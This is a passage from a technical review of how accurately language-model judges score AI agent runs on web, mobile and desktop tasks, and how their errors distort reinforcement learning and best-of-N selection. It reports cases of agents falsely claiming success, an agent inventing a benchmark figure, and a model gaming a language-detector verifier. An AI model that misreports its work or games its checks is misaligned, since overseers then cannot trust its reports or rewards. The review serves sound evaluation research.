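These differences complicate the verifier paper's criticism of AgentRewardBench, which is that an expert disputed 8 of 30 success labels. In one disputed case, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a mattress listing with a phone screenshot. The annotators' success label looks like a plain mistake. But the expert applied the verifier paper's definition of success, so other disputes may be about the definition.

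The expert disputed 27% of the labels, but with only 30 runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%.

If that many success labels are wrong, the checkers' recall of 55.9% is probably too low, because some of the runs they rejected were labeled as successes but were real failures. Their recall would be 165 out of 216, or 76%, if 27% of the 295 success labels (about 79) were wrong and the checkers rejected all of those runs. Even on this generous assumption, they would still have rejected about a quarter of the real successes.

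### What wrong labels do to a judge's measured rates

Suppose a checker labels 100 runs as failures, but 10 of them succeeded in ways the checker wasn't written to recognize. A judge with a true TPR of 90% and a true FPR of 5% would accept, on average, 9 of the 10 successes and 4.5 of the 90 failures. All 13.5 acceptances count as false positives, so the judge's measured FPR is 13.5%.

In general, if a share m of the runs labelled as failures really succeeded, and the judge's errors are unrelated to the checker's:

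measured FPR = m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR

With AgentRewardBench's checkers, m is about 14%. The measured FPR would then be about 17% for the same judge, which is more than three times its true rate, and about 14% for a perfect judge.

The formula also shows that a higher TPR raises the measured FPR, which can make a worse judge look better. A second judge with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 8% would be worse than the first on both rates. On the 100 runs above, it would accept 5 of the successes and about 7.2 of the failures, for a measured FPR of 12.2%, which is lower than the first judge's.

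Wrong success labels have a different effect, which depends on whether the judge makes the same mistakes as the checker. Suppose a checker reads only a document's text and tables, and labels 100 runs as successes even though the agent drew a chart with a wrong value in 10 of them. If the judge sees the chart and correctly rejects those 10 runs, the rejections count as false negatives, which lowers its measured recall but doesn't change its measured FPR.

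Suppose the judge also receives only the text and tables, and accepts all 10 mislabelled runs. It also accepts 5 of another 100 runs that the checker correctly labelled as failures, so its measured FPR is 5%. But with the 10 mislabelled runs included, there are 110 failures and the judge accepted 15 of them, so its true FPR is 13.6%. The mislabelled runs also raise its measured recall, because they count as correctly accepted successes.

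Shi and colleagues describe a real example of this kind of blind spot. Their judge received text and tables from a financial memo but no chart images, and it marked the chart items as correct while stating that it couldn't verify the data. After they added a vision model to read the charts, the judge caught a chart in which a bar showed a loss as a gain. A checker that read only the text would also have missed that error, so comparing its labels with the original judge's would have shown no disagreement on that item.

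### Re-checking the labels

The usual remedy is to have people review the runs on which the judge and the label disagree. They should do this blind, as in Wan and colleagues' review of 71 trajectories, so that they can't favour either source. But reviewing only the disagreements makes the judge look better than it is. Reviewers can confirm or remove apparent judge errors, but they can't find the runs on which the judge and the label are both wrong, because those count as agreements.

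Suppose a checker passes 500 runs and fails 500. The judge accepts 40 of the runs that the checker failed and rejects 30 that it passed. Reviewers examine all 70 and agree with the judge on 27 of the 40 and 20 of the 30. They then examine a random sample of 100 from the 470 runs that the judge and checker both accepted and find 4 real failures, which suggests about 19 among all 470. A similar sample of runs that both rejected contains no real successes.

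| Labels used | Real failures | Failures the judge accepted | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker's original labels | 500 | 40 | 8.0% |
| After reviewing the 70 disagreements | 493 | 13 | 2.6% |
| After also sampling the agreements | about 512 | about 32 | 6.2% |

Reviewing only the disagreements cuts the measured FPR by two thirds, but most of that reduction disappears once the reviewers also sample the agreements. The final figure is still uncertain, because finding 4 failures in 100 runs is consistent with an FPR from about 4% to 11%. If the reviewers were right about the disagreements, the FPR is at least 2.6%, because errors hidden in the agreements can only raise it. A failure that the reward model and the reference label both accepted adds a false positive, and a success that both rejected reduces the number of real failures.

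The same bias can arise when a model helps to clean up human labels. Wan and colleagues had Codex audit the human labels in their own benchmark, CUAStepBench, and it flagged 51 as suspicious. Two annotators reviewed these, corrected 12 and removed 7 cases they couldn't settle. The paper then uses the labels to score several judges, including the same Codex setup. Requiring two people to confirm each change protects against bad corrections. But if Codex and the original annotator made the same mistake, the audit was unlikely to flag it, so Codex's score may be slightly too high. The effect is probably small, because the corrections covered only 4.3% of the final set.

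Reviewers who see only the same screenshots as the judge can also miss the same things. Lù and colleagues let their annotators inspect the environment when the screenshots weren't enough. If a stored trajectory's environment no longer exists, a reviewer may have to mark the outcome as unknown. Studies should report how many such cases they drop, because removing them can make the test easier.

Deliberately corrupting correct results avoids some of these problems. If someone changes a key number in a correct result, the new version is known to be wrong. Shi and colleagues recommend testing every new checker this way, and the same corrupted results can test a judge. If the checker and the judge both accept a corrupted result, they share a blind spot that a review of their disagreements would miss. But these tests cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to introduce, and the share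 of corrupted results that a judge accepts isn't its FPR on the failures that agents actually produce.

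## How accurate are current judges, and which way do they err?

In recent tests on fairly even mixes of successes and failures, the most accurate judges are wrong on about one run in ten, but on a set of deliberately hard cases the best judge is wrong on three in ten. Most judges are *lenient*, meaning their false positive rate is higher than their false negative rate. A large minority are *strict*, and the same model can be lenient with one prompt and strict with another. Because the reference labels contain errors, gaps of two or three points between judges mean little.

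### Judging web agents in 2025 and 2026

Lù and colleagues published AgentRewardBench in April 2025 as the first benchmark for judges of web agents. They ran agents built on four models through 351 web tasks, and six experts labelled the resulting 1,302 trajectories. They set 196 aside for development and scored 12 judges on the other 1,106.

Two of the judges received the agent's thoughts and actions, plus the final page as either a screenshot or a caption written by another model. A third, NNetNav, received summaries of how the page changed at each step. The other nine used a simpler prompt that included the final page as either a screenshot or an *accessibility tree*, a text outline of the page's buttons, links and fields.

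None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. The highest was GPT-4o reading the accessibility tree, with 69.8% precision and 83.1% recall. The test set has 295 successes and 811 failures, so these percentages imply that GPT-4o marked 245 successes and 106 failures as successful.

The judge was slightly more accurate on failures than on successes, with an FPR of 13% and a false negative rate of 17%. Its 106 wrong acceptances and 50 wrong rejections make it look lenient, but it made more wrong acceptances because there were nearly three times as many failures as successes. All 12 judges made more wrong acceptances than wrong rejections, yet by the same reconstruction eight of them had an FPR below their false negative rate.

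A slightly strict judge can still overstate the success rate of an agent that usually fails. On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge put Qwen2.5-VL's success rate at 52.6%, while the experts put it at 33.3%.

In November 2026, *To Jev or Not to Jev* reused 292 of the trajectories to test newer models. Each judge saw the goal, the agent's actions, up to 400 characters of its reasoning at each step, and a shortened accessibility tree of the final page. It replied with a verdict and a probability, without an explanation. The error rates below are reconstructed from the published precision and recall:

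| Judge | Precision | Recall | FPR | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025, on 1,106 runs) | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 8.5% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.3% | 54.3% | 3% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 2% | 65% |

The newer judges are more precise, largely because they accept fewer runs. They reject between a third and two thirds of the successful ones. GPT-4o in 2025 scores higher on Youden's index (0.70) than GPT-5.6 with reasoning (0.58). Part of the gain in precision comes from the smaller set's higher success rate (32%), which would have raised the older judge's precision to about 75%.

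This doesn't mean that judges got worse, because the trajectories and inputs changed along with the models. A judge given shortened evidence may be reasonable not to confirm a success. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest area under the ROC curve in the later test (0.933), so its low recall partly reflects a strict threshold.

### CUAVerifierBench and the Universal Verifier

The Universal Verifier has the lowest published false positive rate of any judge on human-labelled web runs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* introduced it in April 2026, along with a test set called CUAVerifierBench.

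The Universal Verifier first writes a rubric from the task alone, listing separate criteria worth different numbers of points. In an earlier version, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and it tended to choose criteria the agent had already met. The current version then uses a model to rate how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and keeps the top few screenshots for each criterion. It scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's text and once with the screenshots.

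Differences between the two scores can expose things the agent made up. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard score by 6.2%, although the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. A separate pass looks for side effects the user didn't ask for, and another step judges the outcome. Judging one typical run, with 47 screenshots and three criteria, took 65 calls.

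The paper compared it with two earlier judges. WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not its actions. WebJudge receives the actions and up to five relevant screenshots but not the final answer. The test set consists of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench tasks, and contractors labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web tasks.

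| Judge | WebTailBench: FPR | False negative rate | Online-Mind2Web: FPR | False negative rate | Precision (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge (GPT-4o) | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% | 22% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% | 63% |

The last column gives precision on Online-Mind2Web, calculated from reconstructed counts because the paper doesn't report it. Totals of 17 successes and 89 failures reproduce the published accuracy, F1 and error rates of the two older judges. With those totals, the Universal Verifier accepted about 12 successes and 7 failures, so more than a third of the runs it accepted had failed, even though its false positive rate was only 8%.

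On the WebTailBench runs, where about 80 of the 140 succeeded, the same reconstruction gives a precision of about 99%. The lower base rate on Online-Mind2Web explains only a small part of the drop, because precision there would still have been about 93% if the FPR had stayed at 1%.

The 1% figure is probably too optimistic. The researcher who designed the Universal Verifier tested successive versions on the WebTailBench runs, so it was tuned to the same labels used to score it. The Online-Mind2Web runs are a fairer test, although their labels probably favour it too, because annotators had seen its verdicts. Its lead over the older judges is too large for this bias to explain fully. The underlying model doesn't fully explain the lead either. Running the older judges on GPT-5.2 lowered their FPRs, but the rates stayed above the Universal Verifier's, and the judges rejected more successes.

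WebJudge was strict on the WebTailBench runs and lenient on the Online-Mind2Web runs, with the same model and prompts. A judge's leniency therefore depends partly on which runs it evaluates.

### OSReward and the leniency finding

The strongest evidence that judges tend to be lenient comes from OSReward, which Sun and colleagues published in July 2026. They collected 1,019 new trajectories on websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, with agents from four model families and runs of up to 100 steps. Of these, 440 are successes and 579 are failures.

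The 27 judges' accuracy ranged from 69.4% to 89.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 89.5%. On average, the judges accepted 23% of the failures and rejected 7% of the successes. Twenty-three of the 27 were lenient.

Sun and colleagues also used a model to sort the wrong verdicts by type, and people re-checked its labels. They report that wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. In two thirds of all the errors, the judge accepted a task that the agent hadn't finished.

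They say this was the most common error for every judge, making up at least 48% of its mistakes, but their results contradict that claim. GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected about 119 successes and wrongly accepted only about 45 failures. The claim may apply only to the seven judges in their detailed breakdown.

| Judge | Full set: FPR | False negative rate | Hard subset: FPR | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
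| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 9% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 27% | 23% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 3% | 55% | 9% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 14% | 15% | 40% | 31% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 54% | 0.2% | 98% | 1% |

OS-Shepherd-35B is one of the two judges that Sun and colleagues trained partly to avoid accepting false successes. Its errors are nearly balanced on the full set, so learned judges don't have to be lenient.

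The hard subset has 284 trajectories, most of which the human annotators had disagreed on. Many are failures that look like completed tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, at 69.7%. Always answering FAIL would give the same accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.8 did accept 70% of the successes. The judges' average accuracy was 52%. Qwen3-VL-30B, the least accurate, rejected only 3 of the 198 failures.

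Sun and colleagues chose the cases for their difficulty, so these error rates shouldn't be expected in ordinary use. They still show which failures judges miss. Judges did worst on Windows and best on mobile. They caught planning mistakes more easily than mistakes in reading the screen, probably because a bad plan is visible in the agent's text, while finding a misreading requires looking at the screen.

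### Do judges rely on the agent's account?

Sun and colleagues explain leniency by arguing that judges rely more on what the agent writes than on the screenshots. To test what drives a verdict, they changed one part of the input at a time:

| Change to the judge's input | Average loss of accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different choice of screenshots, or no marker showing clicks | Under half a point, or none | 5–7% |
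| Remove the agent's reasoning, keep its actions | 1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Remove both reasoning and actions | 7.2 points | 22.7% |

Rerunning the same judge on the same input with some randomness changed 6–9% of verdicts, so the changes to the screenshots had no more effect than chance variation. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed accuracy by only two or three points, with no trend.

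An earlier experiment by Lù and colleagues had a similar result. Their GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 64.5% and a recall of 78.3% when it was given the agent's text and a screenshot of the final page. With the text but no view of the final page, its precision was 60.7% and its recall 73.9%.

Both experiments show that judges get most of their useful information from text, but this does not establish that agents persuade judges to accept failures. Most of the loss came from removing the record of the agent's actions, while removing its reasoning had a much smaller effect. The screenshot comparison also kept at least one image. A more direct test would remove or reverse only the agent's final claim of success in failed runs and count how many acceptances changed.

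Lù and colleagues describe two cases in which a judge accepted an agent's false account. In one, the agent had to apply a search filter. After several failed attempts, it wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this even though no filter was active. In the other, the user wanted the item in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row but described it as the right one, and a judge that couldn't see the page agreed.

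*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* found that judges can be accurate without seeing the agent's reasoning. The most accurate judge reached 90.9% using the instruction, the actions and up to 48 screenshots. Screenshots also mattered more than in OSReward. Going from one screenshot to 48 raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7 points, depending on the model.

Run length may explain the difference. Forty-eight screenshots covered almost every mobile run in full, so the judge could see a success that happened midway. In OSReward, the judge received only the most recent screenshots from runs of up to 100 steps, and extra images may have added little that the actions didn't already show.

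### MobileJudgeBench: opposite errors from different models

MobileJudgeBench, the test set in the same paper, is the best evidence that not every judge is lenient. It appeared in August 2026 and contains 931 Android trajectories, 53% of them successful, from four agents working in 59 apps. Two to four people labelled each trajectory. The paper tested 30 judges, pairing each of six judging methods with each of five models, and their accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

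The published results imply false positive rates from about 6% to 40%. Nineteen of the 30 judges were lenient, nine were strict, and two had equal false positive and false negative rates. All six judges built on Qwen2.5-VL-72B were lenient, while those built on GPT-5-mini were evenly split between lenient and strict.

GPT-5-mini's error rates depended heavily on the judging method. With the paper's own simple prompt, it accepted 14% of failures and rejected 5% of successes. With a method that showed it only the last screen and its layout, it accepted 7% of failures but rejected 38% of successes.

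To find the causes of the errors, the researchers looked at runs that at least four of the five methods taken from earlier benchmarks got wrong. GPT-5-mini had 48 such runs, of which 30 were wrong rejections. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 78, of which 71 were wrong acceptances. Only 22 runs were on both lists.

| Error | What happens | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong rejections** | | | |
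| Last-frame anchoring | The agent creates a folder, then moves to another screen, and the judge looks only at the end | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar success state | The task is to start a chat, but the judge also expects a sent message | 9 | 4 |
| Invisible state change | The agent adds songs to a queue but never opens the queue | 7 | 1 |
| Verification gap | No screenshot confirms that the agent made a profile private | 2 | 1 |
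| **Wrong acceptances** | | | |
| Constraint violation | The user wants the nearest parking lot, but the agent opens another one | 5 | 27 |
| Partial completion | The agent does only some of what the user asked | 5 | 27 |
| Surface match | The final screen merely resembles the right one | 8 | 17 |

The table helps explain why a stricter judge isn't necessarily more careful. GPT-5-mini often rejected a run because it overlooked evidence from earlier steps. Giving it more screenshots might fix this. In other cases, the record didn't contain the evidence, and only an environment checker could have found it.

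Qwen's wrong acceptances come more from mistakes in comparing the result with the instruction. Of the 71, 54 involved a missed condition or an unfinished part of the task. This matches OSReward, where unfinished tasks caused most of the errors, and the AgentRewardBench example in which the agent didn't buy the cereal. When a judge accepts a failure, the agent has typically completed most of the task.

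### Narrower questions

If judges tend to miss one unfinished part of a task, asking about each part separately should help. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it does. The paper splits 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals that an agent has to complete in order. GPT-5.6 then receives the list of subgoals and the whole trajectory in a single request, which can include hundreds of screenshots.

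The strongest version of the model was correct 94.1% of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for an independent human. People had checked the list of subgoals in advance, which is help that most judges don't get. Tasks average about nine subgoals, so a judge with this error rate could still often be wrong about at least one subgoal in a task.

The model was much worse at recognizing impossible subgoals, such as those requiring a menu option that didn't exist. Human annotators marked subgoals as infeasible in 15.3% of their labels, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning effort. Wang and colleagues suggest that feasibility is partly subjective, because an option can seem missing until someone finds it. But human annotators agreed with each other far more often than the model agreed with them, so subjectivity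 can't be the whole explanation.

### Why the scores can't be ranked against each other

The scores of the MobileJudgeBench judge (90.9%), the OSReward judge (89.7%) and the Universal Verifier (88% on Online-Mind2Web) aren't comparable, because the tests use different agents, tasks, inputs and definitions of success. Even the same judge can score very differently from one test to another. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* shows that WebVoyager's judge agreed with people on 85.3% of tasks in its original evaluation and 78.7% in a later one. On CUAVerifierBench, the same judge's accuracy was 67% on the WebTailBench runs and 48% on the Online-Mind2Web runs.

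Some of that spread comes from differences in the share of runs that succeeded. On Online-Mind2Web, 84% of the runs failed, and the judge accepted 60% of those failures. With the same error rates on a set where 53% of the runs succeeded, as in MobileJudgeBench, its accuracy would have been about 65% instead of 48%. The underlying model also changed between the original evaluation and the later tests.

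How often a judge accepts failed runs depends on which agent produced them, even within a single test. In MobileJudgeBench, the GPT-5-mini judge with the simple prompt accepted 37.5% of the failures of an agent also built on GPT-5-mini, but 10.7% of the other agents' failures. Favouritism may explain some of this gap, but judges built on the other four models also accepted that agent's failures more often, by about 16 points on average. It was the most successful of the four agents, so its failures were probably harder to spot.

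The Universal Verifier's results suggest a similar shift for recall. It accepted 68–69% of Fara-7B's successful runs and 71% of all GPT-5's runs on the WebVoyager benchmark, successful or not. Unless GPT-5 succeeded almost every time, the verifier must have accepted a larger share of GPT-5's successes than of Fara-7B's.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable, because every judge sees the same runs and labels. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* checked whether such rankings hold on new tasks. It picked the most accurate of its 30 judges on five of the six source benchmarks and tested that judge on the sixth, leaving out each benchmark in turn. The chosen judge ranked between first and ninth on the sixth benchmark, and its accuracy was on average 2.2 points below the best judge's. But the same four agents produced the runs in all six benchmarks, so this doesn't show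 that the ranking would hold for a new agent.

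## Why can accepting a failed run do more harm than rejecting a good one?

When a policy learns from a judge's verdicts, a false positive rewards it for doing something wrong, while a false negative usually only withholds a reward for doing something right. The policy can often recover from a false negative, because another attempt may succeed in the same way and be accepted. This suggests that leniency, the more common fault among current judges, is also the more dangerous one, though the argument depends on how often the policy succeeds and is strongest on tasks it mostly fails.

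### One wrong verdict among eight attempts

GRPO converts each attempt's reward into an *advantage*, which sets how strongly the algorithm pushes the policy toward that attempt (if positive) or away from it (if negative). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward signals, gives the formula, which also includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

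Suppose the policy fails the cookie task in all eight attempts, but the judge accepts the one that deleted the browsing history. With a reward of 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The accepted attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, and the other seven get about −0.38. With correct verdicts, all eight rewards would have been 0 and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

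Now suppose one attempt does delete the cookies, but the judge rejects it along with the seven failures. All eight rewards are 0, so all the advantages are 0 too. The policy learns nothing from the successful attempt, which should have had an advantage of +2.65, but it hasn't moved in the wrong direction. It can still learn from a later success if the judge accepts it.

If two attempts succeed and the judge rejects one, the policy can still learn from the other immediately. The accepted success gets +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, when both should have received +1.73. If both attempts used the same method, their combined effect still reinforces it, but about a third less than with correct labels. If they used different methods, the policy learns to avoid the rejected one, even though it works.

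### When the policy usually succeeds

The formula itself treats successes and failures symmetrically. If all eight attempts succeed and the judge rejects one, that error misleads the policy, and a false positive can be the error that merely hides a lesson:

| Real successes among eight | Judge's error | Correct advantages | Actual advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accepts one failure | All 0 | +2.65 for the accepted failure, −0.38 for the rest |
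| 1 | Rejects the success | +2.65 for the success, −0.38 for the rest | All 0 |
| 7 | Accepts the failure | −2.65 for the failure, +0.38 for the rest | All 0 |
| 8 | Rejects one success | All 0 | −2.65 for the rejected success, +0.38 for the rest |

Which error does more harm therefore depends on how often the policy succeeds. If a judge accepts 10% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, and the policy succeeds 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains on average 0.76 false positives and 0.04 false negatives, because there are 19 times as many failures as successes. In 38% of groups, all eight attempts fail and the judge accepts at least one of them, while in only about 1% of groups, exactly one attempt succeeds and the judge rejects all eight.

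If the policy succeeds 95% of the time, these figures apply in reverse, and in 38% of groups all eight attempts succeed but the judge rejects at least one. That may matter less in practice, because a policy that nearly always succeeds at a task has little left to learn from it.

The relevant base rate is the policy's success rate on each task, not its average across tasks. A policy that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the other half has an average success rate of 50%, but half of its groups of runs contain only failures. A false positive in any of those groups would reward the policy for failing.

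How much a single error matters depends on the algorithm. In standard GRPO, a lone accepted attempt in a group of eight gets 2.65 times the advantage of an accepted attempt in an evenly split group. The ratio is 1.75 in Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which every attempt has the same reward, so one false positive keeps a group of eight failures in training when it would otherwise be discarded.

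A wrong verdict has no effect on GRPO if the judge makes the same mistake on every attempt in the group. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example in a set of tool-use environments. A language-model judge and a program disagreed on 1,147 of 1,152 verdicts, but in 139 of the 144 groups, each evaluator gave all eight attempts the same reward. The policy would have learned nothing from those groups whichever evaluator was right.

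Even a false positive that gives one attempt a higher reward than the rest of its group needn't do lasting damage. If a judge accepts failures at random, it reinforces different behaviour each time, and the effects tend to cancel out over many groups. The effects add up if the judge keeps accepting the same kind of failure.

### Choosing one of many attempts

The earlier example of an agent that submits its first accepted attempt showed that false positives can cap success even without training. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove a general version for *best-of-N* selection, in which a judge that answers yes or no picks one of a model's N answers to the same problem. Let p be the model's success rate and α the judge's false positive rate, and suppose the judge never rejects a correct answer. As N grows, the chance that the selected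 answer is correct approaches:

p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

If the model is right 20% of the time and the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers, the limit is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.71. As in the earlier example, this is the judge's precision, because with enough answers the judge will almost certainly accept at least one, and the selected answer is effectively a random draw from those it accepted.

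By contrast, if the judge has no false positives, the chance of selecting a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of answers grows, even if the judge rejects many correct ones. At a 20% success rate, a perfect judge needs 14 answers to have a 95% chance of accepting a correct one, while a judge that rejects half the correct answers needs 29.

When a judge makes both false positives and false negatives, as most do, both errors lower the limit on success. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false positives limit success and false negatives only delay it, which is true when each error occurs alone. In the example above, if the judge also rejects half the correct answers, the limit falls from 0.71 to 0.56. Doubling its false positive rate to 20% instead would have the same effect, because the limit depends on the ratio of the TPR to the FPR.

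The theorem also assumes that the answers are independent and that the model doesn't change. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the same problem affects reinforcement learning, but their proof covers only selection. During training, the policy's success rate changes with each update, so the formula doesn't give a limit on what the trained policy can achieve.

### Early tests with robots and games

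Before language-model agents became common, Lin, Baweja and Held tested this asymmetry on a simpler agent in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019). They used a simulated robot arm that had to move its tip to a target position. The correct reward was positive when the tip was close enough to the target and negative otherwise. They randomly changed a share of the negative rewards to positive in one set of runs, and a share of the positive rewards to negative in another.

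The robot arm still learned the task when the false negative rate was very high, but its performance fell sharply as the false positive rate rose. Lin and colleagues explain that a false positive encourages the robot to return to the wrong place, while a robot that misses one reward can still learn from others.

The experiment only loosely resembles training a language-model agent. The robot received a reward at every step instead of one verdict per attempt, and the errors were random, whereas a judge tends to make particular kinds of mistake. The learning method also used *goal relabelling*, which treats a position the arm reached as if it had been the target. This creates extra successes to learn from and probably makes false negatives less harmful. Language-model agents trained with GRPO on a judge's verdicts don't normally get these extra successes.

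Another result in the same paper shows that false negatives can do serious harm. Lin and colleagues trained a real robot arm with a reward so strict that it had no false positives. Training eventually broke down, which they attribute to the many negative rewards, a large share of which were false. Training with the strict reward worked about as well as training with the correct reward only after they balanced positive and negative examples and filtered out likely false negatives.

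*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines errors closer to those of a judge. Agents played games by following written instructions, and vision-language models, which compare images with text, rewarded them when their behaviour seemed to match the instructions. The models often gave high scores to incomplete attempts or to steps done in the wrong order.

To compare the two errors, they replaced the vision-language model with an artificial reward that used the game's internal data. In the false negative version, they removed the reward from a percentage of the correct locations. In the false positive version, they kept every correct reward but added a small one-time reward at the same percentage of locations on the map. The false positives reduced the agents' final scores more. But a map has many more wrong locations than correct ones, so equal percentages meant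 many more false positives than false negatives.

A second experiment used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the agent had to leave through a particular door. Some agents also received an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations:

| Reward for following instructions | Exploration bonus | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% |
| Correct | No | 100% |
| None | Yes | 100% |
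| Correct | Yes | 100% |
| Small extra rewards for getting near each target | Yes | 73.3% |
| Rewards for later steps even if earlier ones weren't done | Yes | 16.7% |

In the last case, the agent kept trying to collect the reward for walking to the door, although it needed a key to open it. Huang and colleagues treat having no instruction reward as a false negative rate of 100%. On that reading, agents with the exploration bonus did better when the instruction reward missed every success than when it included false positives.

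But the first row supports the opposite conclusion for agents with no exploration bonus. These agents always succeeded with a correct instruction reward and always failed without one, so a false negative rate of 100% did as much harm as possible. A language-model agent that learns only from a judge's verdicts is in a similar position because it has no other signal. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose unusually difficult tasks with few rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

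Huang and colleagues also found that high precision on validation data didn't guarantee useful rewards. In Crafter, a survival game, one reward model had 98% precision on validation data, but an agent trained with it scored 10.8, while an agent without instruction rewards scored 16.8. They attribute the lower score to false positives in situations unlike the validation data. The fixed instructions were also a poor fit for a game that requires quick reactions, so false positives may not explain the whole gap.

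### Tests with language models

More recent experiments support the asymmetry in language models, but the effects are smaller. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO while adding errors to the rewards at fixed rates. These are its average scores on six benchmarks, each averaged over three training runs:

| Error rate | False negatives | False positives |
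|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 48.4 |
| 5% | 48.2 | 47.6 |
| 10% | 47.8 | 46.8 |

A false positive rate of 5% did slightly more harm than a false negative rate of 10%, though the largest loss was only 1.6 points. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) also found that a high false positive rate often does more damage than a high false negative rate, even when the judges being compared have the same Youden's index.

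Models can sometimes learn despite an extremely high false negative rate, provided they can find a way to succeed that the judge accepts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) used a verifier that rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost every correct answer. A Qwen model then learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to fool the language detector by adding repetitive words. Both improved at the task after a delay.

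The false negatives still changed how the models behaved, because they led the models to answer in Chinese when nobody had asked for it. If the verifier had rejected every answer to a category of questions, the models could not have worked around the rejections and would have learned nothing about that category.

Mao and colleagues ran the experiment closest to training an agent with a learned judge. They used GRPO to train a language-model agent in WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must buy a product that meets a list of requirements. The agent practised in a *world model*, another language model that imitates the store and predicts whether each attempt succeeded. These predictions served as rewards, as a judge's verdicts would, and the researchers could check them by repeating the agent's actions in the real WebShop.

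They continued training from the same checkpoint four times, correcting different errors in a random half of the groups:

| Errors corrected | Success on 200 test tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 45.0% |
| False negatives only | 52.5% |
| False positives only | 60.5% |
| Both | 55.0% |

Correcting false positives helped most, but the results are noisy. With 200 tasks, each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, not counting variation between training runs. Correcting both kinds of error also did worse than correcting false positives alone, which is hard to explain if both are harmful.

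The two corrections also fixed different numbers of errors. When Mao and colleagues checked 9,216 attempts from nine checkpoints, they found 2.9 to 10.9 times as many false positives as false negatives. Correcting the false positives removed 72–90% of the total error in the advantages, while correcting the false negatives removed 9–25%. The ratio between these effects is about the same as the ratio between the error counts, which suggests that false positives distorted training more mainly because there were more of them, not because each one did more damage.

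False positives aren't always the larger problem. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, Mao and colleagues found 97 false negatives and 45 false positives, though they didn't train an agent on corrected rewards there.

### Filtering runs for fine-tuning

The asymmetry is simpler when developers fine-tune a model on the runs a judge accepts, because wrongly rejecting a successful run only removes a training example. In GRPO, that mistake can push the model away from a good method.

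Developers can make up for rejected good runs by collecting more attempts, but this doesn't reduce the share of failed runs among the accepted ones. With the earlier example judge and a 5% success rate, about two thirds of the training examples are failed runs whether a developer collects 1,000 attempts or 2,000.

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, measured the effect on a model that answers questions about images. They fine-tuned it on sets of 50,000 answers, of which between 0% and 30% were false positives. Two of their five benchmarks, both in visual mathematics, showed a clear loss:

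| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | No false positives | 30% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| We-Math | 59.1 | 63.1 | 61.3 |
| MathVista | 76.8 | 78.6 | 77.0 |

The false positives removed nearly half of the improvement on We-Math and most of it on MathVista. On the other three benchmarks, scores with 30% false positives were within about half a point of scores with none. The false positives in this experiment were answers with a correct result but faulty reasoning, so copying agent runs that didn't complete the task could do more damage.

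Collecting more attempts also doesn't make up for false negatives when the judge consistently rejects the same kind of success. In the earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, three judges accepted fewer than half of the successful runs that were among the longest or hit the step limit. A developer who filtered with one of these judges would get a dataset with too few examples of long tasks, however many attempts the agent made.

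## When does training survive a faulty judge?

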